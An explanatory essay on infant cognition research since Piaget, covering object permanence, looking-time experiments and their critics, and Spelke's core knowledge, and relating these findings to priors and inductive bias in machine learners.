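# What infant cognition research since Piaget implies about priors for learning machines

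## Piaget's account of infancy and the idea of a prior

Research on infant cognition studies what babies understand about objects, people and quantities before they can talk, and how they come to understand it. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980) gave the field its first detailed theory in the 1930s. He held that a newborn has no concept of a lasting object and that every child builds one over roughly two years by acting on things. From the 1980s, experimenters who timed how long infants look at events found signs of much earlier understanding. Psychologists still disagree about where this understanding comes from.

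People who build learning machines have a version of the same dispute. A machine that learns from examples must go beyond them, and it can do so only if it already favours some conclusions over others. A learner's *prior* is what it assumes, before seeing the data at hand, about which hypotheses are likely. Infants learn, so they must have priors of some kind. The dispute is over whether those priors are already about objects and people or whether something more general would be enough. This matters for machines because human infants are the best-studied case of a learner that reliably arrives at human concepts.

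### Schemes, assimilation and accommodation

In *Piaget's Theory*, a late summary of his own work, Piaget (1976) argued that children construct knowledge by doing things to objects, such as pushing them, pulling them, and taking them apart. He rejected the familiar views that the mind copies the external world and that knowledge unfolds from structures already formed inside the child.

Piaget's unit of analysis is the *scheme*, which is what stays the same when a child repeats an action in new circumstances. For example, a child uses the same scheme each time she pushes something with a stick. *Assimilation* is fitting a new thing into an existing scheme, and *accommodation* is changing the scheme to suit the new thing. A baby who sucks his thumb assimilates it to the sucking he already does at the breast, and the sucking accommodates because a thumb needs different mouth movements. Piaget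 thought that the two processes always occur together. He wrote assimilation as a formula, T + I → AT + E, where T is the existing structure, I the new material, AT the strengthened structure and E whatever the structure leaves out. If T sorts objects by colour, for instance, their weight is part of E.

Newborns have a sucking reflex and, on Piaget's account, an innate tendency to use it. Ginsburg and Opper (2016), in the textbook chapter *Infancy*, describe how Piaget's son Laurent, on his second day, made sucking movements between meals with nothing in his mouth. He sometimes did this soon after a feed, so hunger did not explain it. Piaget concluded that infants exercise any scheme they have, simply because they have it. At twenty days Laurent could tell the nipple from the skin around it, and Piaget thought he had learned to do so through repeated sucking.

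### How infants come by permanent objects

Piaget called the first two years the *sensorimotor period* because the child's intelligence then consists of perceiving and acting, without language. Its central achievement is *object permanence*, the expectation that an object continues to exist while hidden. Piaget (1954) wrote in *The Construction of Reality in the Child* that the object concept, "far from being innate or given readymade in experience", takes shape little by little. In his account, the infant at first perceives pictures that come and go rather than lasting objects.

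Piaget distinguished six stages. For about the first four months, infants recognise familiar sights but make no particular response when things vanish. From four to ten months, they may continue a movement they have already begun, such as a grasp, but they do not search systematically. They then begin to search systematically, but take no account of where the object has moved. From about twelve months, they follow every move made in plain view, and from sixteen to eighteen months they can also work out moves made out of sight. The ages are approximate, and he cared more about the order.

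Piaget credited a baby with object permanence only if the baby searched for a vanished object in a way that went beyond the action in progress. When his son Laurent was two months old, Piaget would appear now and then at one spot above the hood of the bassinet, and Laurent kept watching that spot after Piaget had gone. Piaget did not count this as object permanence, because Laurent might only be continuing to look, and the picture he expected might be, for him, a product of looking. This standard is strict, and it also makes evidence of the concept depend on manual skill. A baby who knew that a toy was under a cloth but could not organise the retrieval would fail the test.

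For Piaget, the mature concept of an object also requires some geometry. A child who understands that objects move in a single space must treat a move from A to B followed by one from B to C as equivalent to a move from A to C, and a move from A to B and back as no change. Mathematicians call such a system of moves a group. In behaviour, it means being able to return to a starting point and to take a detour. Piaget thought children build this system by coordinating their own movements, and that only then does an object have a position for them that is independent of their actions.

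Piaget's account rests on observations that he and his wife Valentine made of their own three children, Jacqueline, Lucienne and Laurent. The Centre Jean Piaget (2024), in *La construction du réel chez l'enfant*, describes the French original of the 1954 book as drawing on these shared observations. Ginsburg and Opper list the obvious weaknesses: no second observer to check reliability, no statistics, incomplete controls, and parents as judges of their own children. They also point out that independent investigators have generally replicated what Piaget saw. His explanations of the children's behaviour have held up less well than his descriptions of it.

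### The A-not-B task

In the best known of those observations, an infant searches for a toy in the wrong place. When Jacqueline was ten months old, Piaget hid her toy parrot twice under the left side of a mattress, and she found it both times. As she watched, he then slowly moved it to the right side and hid it there, but she turned to the left and looked where it had been before. Piaget reports a similar case from ordinary play. An eleven-month-old boy had once retrieved a ball from under an armchair. When the ball later rolled under a sofa and he could not find it there, he went back across the room and looked under the armchair.

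Psychologists call this the *A-not-B error* and test for it with a standard procedure. Dunn and Bremner (2019), in *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*, ran it with nine-month-olds at a table with two wells. The experimenter lowered a toy in and out of well A three times while counting aloud, then covered both wells at once. Five seconds later, the infant's chair slid forward so that the infant could reach. After five such trials at A, the experimenter hid the toy in B and kept everything else the same. In the standard version, 15 of 16 infants reached correctly on the last A trial, but only 3 did on the first B trial.

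Piaget took the error to mean that the infant still half believes the object depends on the action. Reaching to A produced it before, so reaching to A should produce it again. But whether infants make the error also depends on features of the task that should not affect such a belief. The error becomes more likely the longer the infant has to wait, and Dunn and Bremner cite an earlier experiment in which infants made it with the toy uncovered and in full view at B. In their own study, infants corrected themselves sooner when the experimenter looked towards B. Researchers have therefore proposed many rival explanations based on memory, motor habit and social cues. Many now use the task to measure executive functioning (the ability to hold something in mind and to suppress a habitual response) or closely related abilities. Ramos, Pereira and Baptista (2026), in *Executive functioning in the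 first 24 months*, found 53 papers that used it this way.

### What later research revised

Three of Piaget's claims came under pressure.

Piaget held that infants discover object permanence at nine to twelve months. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) describes an experiment in which babies watched a screen swing back and forth like a drawbridge, before a box was placed in its path. Infants looked longer when the screen appeared to pass through the space where the hidden box stood than when it stopped against the box. If that reaction reflects an expectation about the box, infants have some form of object permanence at five months.

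The second is the role of the hands. Five-month-olds do not lift cloths to recover toys, so manual search can hardly be how they acquire whatever the looking times reveal. Whether infants search also depends on how the object is hidden. Shinskey and Munakata (2003) note that infants reliably reach for objects hidden by darkness at about five to seven months, well before they search under covers.

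The third is the reading of the A-not-B error as a sign of a defective object concept, for the reasons already given.

Some researchers dispute the revision. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, ran variants of the drawbridge experiment with 36 infants and concluded that the babies were responding to how novel or familiar each display was. Even taken at face value, the 1985 result only concerns when infants have the expectation. A five-month-old has had five months to watch things go behind other things. An innate expectation is one that comes from biological development and is not learned from experience. Showing that this early expectation is innate requires a further argument about priors, covering what infants could learn in that time and from what starting point.

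### Bayes' rule

The standard account of how a prior combines with evidence is a theorem of probability, *Bayes' rule*:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis and d is the data. P(h) is the prior, the probability the learner gives the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(d | h), the *likelihood*, is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. P(h | d), the *posterior*, is the probability the learner should give the hypothesis after seeing the data. P(d) is the overall probability of the data, summed over all the hypotheses the learner is considering, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

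An idealised learner has two hypotheses about toys under cloths. (The example doesn't assume that babies do this arithmetic.) The first is that a covered toy stays put unless somebody takes it, so it is there nine times in ten when the cloth comes off. The second is that it is there only half the time. If the cloth comes off three times and the toy is there every time, a learner who began by thinking the hypotheses equally likely now gives the first a probability of about 85%, while one who began by giving it 1% gives it only about 6%. Ten reappearances in a row would bring the second learner to about 78%, so enough evidence can make up for an unhelpful prior, but no amount can raise a probability that starts at zero.

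A third hypothesis is that covered toys cease to exist and come back into existence when uncovered, exactly as often as the first hypothesis predicts they will be there. This is similar to the world Piaget attributed to young infants. The first and third hypotheses give every uncovering the same likelihood, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value no matter how many uncoverings a learner sees. To tell them apart, the learner needs a different kind of evidence, such as a lump under the cloth or a drawbridge that stops short.

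### Why no learner can do without a bias

Many learning machines have no explicit list of hypotheses with probabilities attached, but they still favour some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. Anything in a learner that causes this is called *inductive bias*, a broader term than "prior" that does not imply error. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances" (quoted in Gordon and desJardins).

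A small example shows why consistency alone is not enough. Suppose objects differ only in being round or flat, red or blue, and heavy or light, which makes eight possible objects. The learner has to say which of them roll. Each can be labelled yes or no, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label the whole set.

The learner now sees six of the eight with their correct labels. Every round object among them rolls and every flat one does not. The two it has not seen are the round, red, heavy object and the flat, red, heavy one. Of the 256 labellings, just four agree with everything seen so far, and they differ only on the two missing objects:

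| Labelling | Round, red, heavy | Flat, red, heavy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no |

Each unseen object is labelled yes in exactly two of the four labellings and no in the other two. A learner that gives all consistent labellings equal weight therefore assigns yes and no equal probability for each unseen object, so the six examples have not helped it predict either one. A seventh label would not help with the eighth, since two labellings would remain, one with yes for the last object and one with no. In general, with k inputs unseen, 2ᵏ labellings remain, and any given unseen input is labelled yes in half of them. Realistic settings have too many possible inputs for a learner to see them all. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, which is more than 10³⁰.

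Most people would bet on the second labelling because they prefer rules that mention one property, and "round things roll" is the only such rule that fits all six examples. This preference lets them make two predictions from six observations. It could also be wrong. If heavy red things are glued down, the fourth labelling is the true one, and a learner committed to one-property rules could never represent it.

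The example proves that a learner needs some bias, but not that it must start with concepts like *object* or *agent*. A preference for simple rules is enough here, and that preference isn't specific to any subject matter. The bias also doesn't have to be present when learning begins, since a learner can acquire a prior from one set of experiences and apply it to the next. How strong and how specific the bias must be depends on the data and on what the world is like, so we can't determine it by counting labellings.

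### Where a bias can sit, and what "innate" can mean

In a machine a bias can sit in at least five places.

| Place | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Which parts connect and which computations they share | An image network that applies the same small detector at every position, so that what it learns in one corner holds in the others |
| Objective | Which errors training reduces | Predicting the next frame of a video, as against naming what is in it |
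| Starting weights | The strengths of the connections before the first example | Random values, or values copied from a network trained on something else |
| Data and their order | What the learner meets, how often and in what sequence | Simple sentences before sentences with embedded clauses |
| Reward | Which outcomes a learner that acts will come to seek | Points for reaching a goal, or for finding something new |

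Psychologists arrived at a similar list. Elman, Bates, Johnson and colleagues (1996) complained in *Rethinking Innateness* that calling a behaviour innate usually explains nothing about how it develops, and they distinguished three levels at which biology might constrain the outcome. Elman (1999) paired each level with its counterpart in artificial neural networks in *Origins of language*.

*Representational* innateness is the strongest kind. The genes would fix the fine pattern of connections between neurons, and with it a specific piece of knowledge, much as someone might set a network's weights by hand before training. *Architectural* innateness covers the types of neuron and their learning rules, the layering of a region, and the routes between regions. In a network, the equivalents include the learning algorithm, the number of layers and whether signals loop back. Innateness of *timing*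 concerns when things happen in development. Elman's example is that birds seem to have kept the genetic information for making teeth, since biologists can start tooth formation by combining chick tissue with mouse tissue. On this account, birds lost their teeth because a change in the timing of development stopped the tissues that form a tooth from interacting. In networks, timing includes feeding in the data by increments.

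Elman and his co-authors accepted that architecture and timing could be innate but rejected innate representations, at least for higher cognition. One reason was the plasticity of the cortex. When experimenters transplanted pieces of fetal cortex to a new region, or rerouted visual signals to auditory cortex, the tissue took on properties suited to its new input. Another reason was that the genome holds too little information to specify such representations directly. Elman cites an estimate that describing an adult human body takes about 5 × 10²⁸ bits, while the genome contains about 10⁹. Genetically identical *C. elegans*, nematode worms with 959 body cells, can have nearly the same neural wiring, but the wiring of identical human twins differs.

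The arithmetic rules out a genome that lists every connection, but a few genetic instructions could still reliably grow a circuit that treats hidden objects as persisting, much as a short program can draw a very large pattern. The transplants show that cortex can adapt to a type of sensory input, but they don't show that nothing about objects is specified in advance. The distinction that *Rethinking Innateness* stresses most, between mechanism and content, survives these objections. An ability can be entirely about faces, grammar or objects and still come from a learning mechanism that is specific to none of them. The book also insists that the blank slate is "doomed to failure" and that every network model has some constraints before it learns.

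Some would drop the word "innate" altogether. Mameli and Bateson (2006) examined many candidate scientific definitions and found none entirely satisfactory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* keeps the word because influential researchers still frame their views in terms of it. The word does little harm if we specify what is supposed to be innate. To do that, we need to add a fourth item to the three levels, innate drives, which are the unlearned sources of reward or aversion that shape what a creature comes to want.

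The question "Is it innate?" then has a different answer for each. In Piaget's theory of object permanence, the concept is not innate. That was his main claim, and the one the looking-time experiments called into question. Much of the architecture is innate, since the child is born with reflexes, senses, and the capacity to assimilate and accommodate. Piaget left some room for innate timing by counting maturation among the influences on development, and later evidence supports a larger role for it. Ramos and colleagues report that changes in the prefrontal cortex between seven and twelve months are associated with better performance on the A-not-B task. The tendency that set Laurent sucking on nothing two days after birth is a very clear case of an innate drive.

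## What infants' looking times show

Most of the evidence against Piaget's timetable comes from experiments that require infants only to look. In the usual design, called *violation of expectation*, psychologists show infants a possible event and an impossible one and time how long the infants look at each. Longer looking at the impossible event is supposed to show that the infants expected something else. This inference depends on several further assumptions, which critics have disputed almost since the method began.

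### From a look to an expectation

The method grew out of *habituation*. Infants look less and less at something they see repeatedly, and they usually look longer when something new replaces it. If they do look longer, they can tell the two apart.

Baillargeon and colleagues used this to test object permanence in their 1985 drawbridge experiment, with 21 infants who averaged 5 months and 12 days old. Each infant sat on a parent's lap in front of a small stage, and the parent wore glasses that blocked the view. Two observers watched the infant through peepholes and pressed a button whenever the infant looked at the stage. The observers could not see the events and did not know their order.

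At first the stage held only a screen, which swung away from the infant through 180 degrees and then returned. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds. Trials continued until looking time over three consecutive trials was at most half that over the first three, which took about seven trials. An experimenter then put a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen stopped at the box after 120 degrees. In the impossible event, it completed the full 180. A one-way mirror let the experimenters switch to a second stage without a box. The infants saw the two events alternately, up to three times each.

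The infants had already seen the 180-degree swing many times, while the 120-degree swing was new. An infant who forgot about the box once it was out of sight should therefore have looked longer at the 120-degree swing, which was the possible event. Instead, the infants looked longer at the impossible event (p = 0.0004). Another 22 infants saw the box to one side of the screen, out of its path, and showed no overall preference.

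To conclude that infants expected the screen to stop, we have to assume that infants look longer at what they did not expect, that they noticed and remembered the box, and that nothing else about the impossible event held their attention. We also have to assume that the event violated the expectation the experimenters had in mind, not a simpler one. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, defend the method but agree that longer looking alone is never enough and that each experiment needs control conditions. They also explain that "surprise" is a technical term in this field. Infants rarely make surprised faces at impossible events and are more likely to go still and look serious. The reaction may also depend on the setting. *Amazed or Amused* (2026) cites earlier findings that infants smile and laugh at odd but possible events when people perform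 them.

### Rods, balls and dolls

Two years before the drawbridge experiment, Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, used plain habituation to test whether four-month-olds see a partly hidden object as a single object. They habituated 16 infants to a rod moving from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. They then removed the block and showed the infants a complete rod and a rod with a gap where the block had been. If the infants had perceived a single rod behind the block, the broken rod should have seemed new and they should have looked at it longer. Looking time rose by an average of 32.2 seconds when the broken rod first appeared, but by only 0.6 seconds for the complete rod. Another 16 infants had first watched a display in which only the top of the rod moved, and their looking time rose by about 8 seconds for both test rods.

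The effect depended on motion. In a second experiment the rod stood still, and infants looked about equally at the complete and broken rods, even though the visible ends matched in colour and lined up. Adults would see one rod in both cases. Kellman and Spelke concluded that infants treat surfaces that move together as connected, rather than filling in hidden parts by choosing the simplest shape, as Gestalt psychologists had thought. Piaget's theory doesn't fit the result either, since four-month-olds have not yet learned to coordinate their actions on objects. The experiment shows how infants see an object that is present. Nothing impossible happens in it, so it doesn't show what they believe about an object that has vanished.

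Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1992), in *Origins of knowledge*, tested whether infants expect an object moving out of sight to obey *continuity*, the principle that objects travel on unbroken paths, and *solidity*, the principle that two objects cannot be in the same place at the same time. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe one of the tests, in which a ball moved behind a screen towards a wall. The screen then lifted to show the ball at rest either on the near side of the wall or on the far side, as though it had passed through. Infants looked longer when it was on the far side. Margoni and colleagues report that infants of two and a half months detected a violation of this kind.

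Young infants did not show similar expectations about gravity or inertia. Kim and Spelke (1992), in *Infants' Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion*, showed infants videos of a ball on a slope. Seven-month-olds looked longer when the ball sped up going uphill or slowed down going downhill, but five-month-olds did not. Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994), in *Early knowledge of object motion*, found that infants of six and ten months expected a hidden object's path to be connected and unobstructed, while infants of four and six months gave no sign of expecting it to keep moving smoothly in the same direction. Infants' failure to react to some of these violations suggests that they do not simply look longer at anything adults find odd.

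*Addition and subtraction by human infants* (Wynn, 1992) applied the method to number. Some infants saw one doll on a stage. A screen came up to hide it, and a hand visibly placed a second doll behind the screen. The screen then dropped to show either two dolls or only one. Other infants saw a hand remove one doll from a hidden pair. The first experiment tested 32 infants averaging about five months old, and the second tested 16 more. Their combined looking times were as follows.

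| What the infants saw | One doll at the end | Two dolls at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One doll, then one added | 13.0 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| Two dolls, then one removed | 9.6 seconds | 12.7 seconds |

Both groups looked longer at the wrong number. But infants might have expected only that adding a doll would change the display. Wynn therefore tested another 16 infants on one plus one and showed them either two or three dolls at the end. They looked at two dolls for 10.0 seconds and at three for 11.9 seconds. Wynn concluded that five-month-olds can work out exact results and that humans may be born with this ability.

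These numbers are less impressive than the conclusion. The differences in looking time range from one to about three seconds, and Wynn used one-tailed tests, which make significance easier to reach when the result is in the predicted direction. Wynn also excluded 36 infants, 19 of them for strongly preferring one number before the test began, but reports that dropping the preference criterion left the pattern in the first two experiments unchanged.

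### Familiar displays and busy displays

Infants often prefer to keep looking at something familiar until they have finished taking it in. Margoni and colleagues cite an experiment in which infants of three and a half months preferred a familiar object to a new one after seeing the familiar one for 10 seconds, but preferred the new one after 30 seconds. For infants of six and a half months, the corresponding times were 5 and 15 seconds. In the drawbridge experiment, the impossible event contained the familiar 180-degree swing, so infants who were still taking in that swing would have looked longer at it without thinking about the box.

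Rivera, Wakeley and Langer argued in 1999 that infants simply like to watch more movement, and a screen that swings through 180 degrees moves more than one that stops at 120. Bogartz and colleagues based their case for novelty and familiarity on a design meant to separate the competing explanations. They habituated each infant to one of three events: a full swing with no block, a swing that stopped at a block, or a full swing seemingly through a block. They then tested every infant on all three events and on a short swing with no block.

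The control group in the original experiment is the obvious reply to both objections. After the same habituation, those infants saw the same two swings with the box out of the way, and they had no overall preference. This is good evidence but not decisive. Control infants who saw the 180-degree swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials, so the larger movement may have attracted some attention by itself. Baillargeon and colleagues also analysed the two groups separately, and finding a significant preference in one group but not in the other does not establish that the groups differ.

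Later experiments give stronger grounds for rejecting the familiarity explanation. In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987), among the youngest infants, those who habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event, while those who failed to habituate looked equally at both events. If unfinished processing were responsible, the infants who failed to habituate should have shown the larger effect. Other experiments have no habituation phase. Margoni and colleagues describe one in which 4.5-month-olds saw a hand let go of a box either on a platform or in midair beside it. The box stayed put each time, and infants looked longer when it was in midair. When the hand kept hold of the box, the difference disappeared.

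In 1998 the psychologist Marshall Haith argued more generally that there is always another low-level explanation, since ruling out one or two leaves dozens more. Margoni and colleagues concede that this is "in some ways correct", but reply that many of these explanations are hard to believe. Their example is an experiment in which a tall toy rabbit and a short one passed behind a screen with a window in its upper half. Neither rabbit appeared in the window. Infants of five and a half months looked longer at the tall rabbit's disappearance, presumably because they expected to see it in the window. Bogartz and two co-authors had proposed that infants watched only a thin strip of the screen at the height of the rabbit's face. For the tall rabbit, that strip included part of the window, so the strip looked new. But the infants saw the two rabbits in alternation, so the proposal requires that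 they never noticed the window on the short rabbit's turns, even though it was about seven times the size of that rabbit's face.

A second finding about the rabbits is harder to explain away. Infants who had first seen two tall rabbits, one on either side of the screen, did not look longer when the tall rabbit later failed to appear in the window. They seem to have worked out that there were two rabbits, one on each side of the window. The test events were the same as before, so their appearance cannot account for the change in looking. But the argument rests on an absence of preference, which can have many causes in a small group.

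### Whether the infants were adding

Wynn's result is more vulnerable. Bremner (2017) describes an alternative explanation from Cohen and Marks that uses just two preferences, one for the display seen before the screen came up and one for displays with more things in them. When a doll is added, the first preference would make infants look longer at the wrong answer of one and the second would make them look longer at two, so the preferences partly cancel out. When a doll is taken away, both would make infants look longer at the wrong answer of two. The effect should therefore be bigger for subtraction, as it is in the combined figures (3.1 seconds against 1.1 for addition). The preference for three dolls over two also fits this explanation. However, Wynn's infants had shown little or no preference for the larger number before the test, and the effects for addition and subtraction were about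 equal in the smaller second experiment.

Cohen and Marks also obtained Wynn's pattern without adding or subtracting items, by showing infants one or two items and then testing them. Carey (2002), in *Evidence for numerical abilities in young infants*, accepted that they had made their alternative plausible but argued that it does not explain the wider body of results. Carey also noted that many independent laboratories have replicated Wynn's experiment. Those replications show that the looking pattern is real, but they don't help to choose between two explanations that both predict it. Moore and Cocas (2006), in *Perception Precedes Computation*, reproduced the effect using Wynn's statistical approach, but a fuller analysis showed that boys and girls had behaved differently and that the boys had not done what Wynn would have predicted.

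Even if infants keep track of the dolls, they may not be doing arithmetic. An infant who remembers each doll behind the screen will notice if one is missing, just as she would if a single hidden doll vanished. In *Do infants understand simple arithmetic*, Simon, Hespos and Rochat replicated Wynn's finding and showed that infants reacted to the wrong number whether or not the objects had also changed identity. They preferred the arithmetical reading but also discussed whether infants were using principles of how objects behave. The second reading assumes less, and under it Wynn's experiment is further evidence of object permanence.

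### How far to trust looking times

Researchers still disagree about whether to use the violation-of-expectation method. Paulus (2022) treats a method as a hypothesis that can fail, and concludes that psychologists should give this one up. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) reply that thousands of studies have used it and that the evidence supports its validity.

The best evidence on this comes from *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 76 published and unpublished studies. Kunin and colleagues registered their plan in advance, which limits the scope for choosing an analysis by its result. They found that looking is independently affected by perceptual novelty, which is how different a test event looks from what the infant saw before, and conceptual novelty, which is whether the event breaks a rule about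 objects or people. The critics are therefore right that surface features influence the results, but surface features do not explain all of them. Because this conclusion is about many studies taken together, it doesn't establish which kind of novelty any particular experiment, such as Wynn's, measured.

Individual infants also seem to respond consistently over time. Margoni and colleagues report that the infants who reacted most strongly at 11 months to an object passing through an obstacle also reacted most strongly at 17 months to an object that stayed up without support. Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, note that many events that hold infants' attention are ones that adults rate as surprising. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that infants and adults react for the same reasons.

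Infants do not always look longer at more surprising events. In an experiment by Kidd and co-authors, seven-month-olds looked away sooner from both very predictable and very improbable events than from those in between. Margoni and colleagues reply that this was a different kind of task, since a screen could rise and fall up to 1,260 times in a session and objects came and went so often that infants had little reason to believe in their permanence. Their reply seems fair, but it implies that infants look longer at what they did not expect only under certain conditions, and nobody has a complete list of them.

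Margoni and colleagues list many reasons infants who have an expectation might not show it. The events may go by too fast, there may be too many trials or too few, or the infant may be tired or stressed. In a few experiments infants even looked longer at the expected event. One of the three researchers once found this in pilot work when a catchy tune accompanied the display, and the pattern reversed when the tune stopped. Each explanation is plausible, but together they make it easy to excuse an unwelcome result after the fact, so preregistration and large samples matter more here than in most fields. Classic infant findings do not always replicate. When many laboratories jointly repeated a different classic experiment, on infants' preference for helpful characters, they did not find the preference, although that experiment measured infants' choices, not their looking times.

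Even when looking times suggest that infants have a prior about objects, they don't show how strong it is. If infants look four seconds longer at one impossible event and two seconds longer at another, it doesn't follow that they found the first more surprising.

### Why infants who look do not reach

Five-month-olds seem to know that a hidden box is still there, yet they don't lift a cloth to get a toy hidden under it. Baillargeon and colleagues suggested that infants this age cannot yet perform one action to make another possible, a skill that appears at around eight or nine months. They doubted that forgetting explained the failure, because infants in the drawbridge experiment had to remember the box for at least three seconds, and few search tasks require them to remember an object for much longer.

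This explanation does not work for older children. Two-year-olds can search well, yet Hood's *Predicting the outcomes of physical events* describes experiments in which they failed search tasks that matched the solidity test four-month-olds pass by looking. This may be because a child in a looking test sees the outcome and only has to register that something is wrong with it, while a child in a search test has to work out the outcome beforehand.

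Margoni and colleagues similarly think that infants sometimes predict how an event will end, and at other times only check the ending against what they know after seeing it. They say that researchers need new measures to tell which is happening on a given trial. The word "expectation" in the method's name may therefore be too strong. Infants may know enough to recognise an impossible outcome, but not enough to reach for the right place.

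### Objects at two, five and twelve months

Newborns fail the rod test. Slater and colleagues reported in 1990 that newborns looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen two separate pieces behind the block. Poor perception of motion may be part of the reason, since four-month-olds do not see a complete rod either unless it moves. But it may not be the whole reason, because four-month-olds who watched a still rod had no preference, while newborns apparently saw two pieces. Scott Johnson puts the earliest evidence of infants passing the test at two to four months.

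At about two months, infants can see some partly hidden objects as whole when the visible parts move together. The evidence about fully hidden objects starts slightly later. At two and a half months, infants look longer if an object disappears behind one screen and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap between them. Margoni and colleagues report that infants of this age also look longer when an object passing behind a screen with a low window appears in the window. They seem to expect anything behind a screen to be invisible, whatever the screen's shape. A preference for strange-looking displays would be unlikely to make infants look longer at an ordinary event, so this mistake is some of the best evidence that they have expectations. They begin to correct it within about a month, which is evidence that they also revise their expectations.

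Many experiments with different displays suggest that by five months infants represent a hidden object as continuing to exist in a particular place and as blocking other objects. This conclusion seems secure, though the critics cited above would disagree. Infants keep track of few details about hidden objects. By this age they notice if an object changes shape behind a screen, but they do not notice a change of pattern until about seven and a half months or a change of colour until about eleven and a half. They can tell that a doll is missing from a pair, but it is not safe to conclude that they can add.

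Twelve-month-olds know much more, and they can also search by hand, so the evidence no longer comes from looking alone. But their knowledge has grown unevenly. At three and a half months, infants react when a tall object disappears behind a short screen, but they do not react when it disappears inside a short container until seven and a half months, under a short cover until twelve months, or inside a short tube until fourteen months. They seem to learn which features matter for each kind of event separately, since with one general rule about size they should have passed all four tests at about the same age. Spelke (2023), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, attributes the earliest expectations to core knowledge, a set of specialised systems that guide this later learning.

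Even twelve-month-olds can miss things that seem obvious to adults. In an experiment that Margoni and colleagues describe, two balls that differed in size, pattern and colour came out from behind a screen one at a time. When the screen dropped to reveal only one ball, the infants did not look longer, although infants that age can usually detect a change in any one of those features.

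## Core knowledge as an innate starting point

Infants a few months old seem to expect hidden objects to persist, and psychologists disagree about where this expectation comes from. Elizabeth Spelke, the Harvard psychologist who worked on the rod and drawbridge experiments, thinks it is innate. In *What Babies Know* (2022), she argued that children learn so quickly because they start with at least six specialised cognitive systems, which she calls *core knowledge*. Each system represents a few abstract properties of one kind of thing.

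### Six systems and what they have in common

| System | What it represents | One of its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Bodies that hold together, move on unbroken paths and cannot pass through each other | Ten-month-olds do not use the difference between a toy duck and a shoe to work out that there are two objects |
| Places | Distances and directions in the surroundings | Toddlers who have lost their bearings ignore a brightly coloured wall |
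| Number | Roughly how many things are in a set | Newborns can tell 4 from 12 but not 4 from 8 |
| Forms (geometry) | The typical shapes and uses of kinds of thing, perhaps especially plants | Researchers have studied this system least |
| Agents | Beings that move themselves and act efficiently towards goals | Newborns attend equally to the movements of a human and of a hen |
| Social beings | Beings that share attention and emotion and form lasting bonds | Newborns attend equally to the direct gaze of a human, a monkey and a sheep |

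Spelke places core knowledge between perception and belief. It works automatically and unconsciously, as perception does, when someone attends to the right kind of thing, but like belief it concerns things nobody can see directly, such as the direction of a distant place or another person's intentions. It appears early and keeps the same limits into adulthood, and many other animals have it too.

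Experiments on navigation illustrate most of this. In the 1980s, Cheng and Gallistel showed rats where food was in a rectangular room and then disoriented them. The rats searched at the right distance and direction from the walls but ignored landmarks, even when one wall was white and the rest were black. Hermer and Spelke found that disoriented 18-month-old children also ignored coloured walls and toys. Adults do use landmarks, but in a room without any, many said they had guessed which corner held a hidden object, even though they had searched only the corners that fitted the room's shape. The toddlers' failure is better evidence of a shared mechanism than success would have been, because many different mechanisms could lead a rat and a child to the right corner, but it would be odd for unrelated mechanisms to miss the same obvious clue.

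Spelke also argues that these properties should go together. A system inherited from a remote ancestor has had to serve descendants in very different habitats, so it probably represents something general, like plants, rather than something local, like coconuts. A system that general will be useful at every age. It will also have lasted only if brain systems that evolved later could not switch it off, which is a reason to expect it to run automatically. This argument makes the combination plausible, but each system still needs its own evidence. Spelke considers the evidence clearest for objects, places and number, and knows of no detailed model of the social system.

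### The object system

Spelke credits infants with a few principles about objects. The looking-time experiments tested two of them, continuity and solidity. She also holds that infants expect an object to stay in one piece as it moves (*cohesion*) and to affect other objects only by touching them (*contact*).

As evidence for cohesion, *Perceptual (roots of) core knowledge* (Scholl, 2024) cites an experiment in which infants lost track of quantity when a single cracker split in two. Adults also have trouble keeping track of an object that divides. Some of the evidence for contact comes from an experiment in which three-month-olds watched someone reach over a barrier to an object that lit up when touched. Once the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer if the hand still took the roundabout route. They did not do so if the object had lit up without being touched, so contact seems to affect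 whether infants treat a reach as causing something.

The system responds to an object's motion through the room rather than working directly on the image in the eye. In a follow-up to the rod experiment, experimenters moved four-month-olds in a chair so that a moving rod stayed in the same part of their visual field. The infants still saw one connected rod. When the rod was still and only the infants moved, its image shifted across their eyes, but they did not see it as connected.

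Spelke favours a proposal by Ullman and Tenenbaum that the object system works like a physics engine, the program in a video game that calculates how things move. The engine keeps a rough three-dimensional model of the scene, with a size, shape, mass, position and motion for each object, and uses approximate Newtonian mechanics to calculate where everything will be a moment later. An infant with such a model could run it forwards to predict where a hidden ball will go. She could also use Bayes' rule to infer things she cannot see, such as an object's weight, from what she sees.

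The infant's model of objects seems to track where things are and how they move, and to ignore what they are. Xu and Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a shoe that came out from opposite sides of a screen, one at a time. When the screen was removed, the infants were no more surprised by one object than by two. They had noticed that the duck and the shoe differed, since they looked longer during these events than when both objects were shoes, but they did not use the difference to count objects. Other infants, who saw objects appear from behind two screens with a gap between them, did expect two, because a single object would have had to cross the gap.

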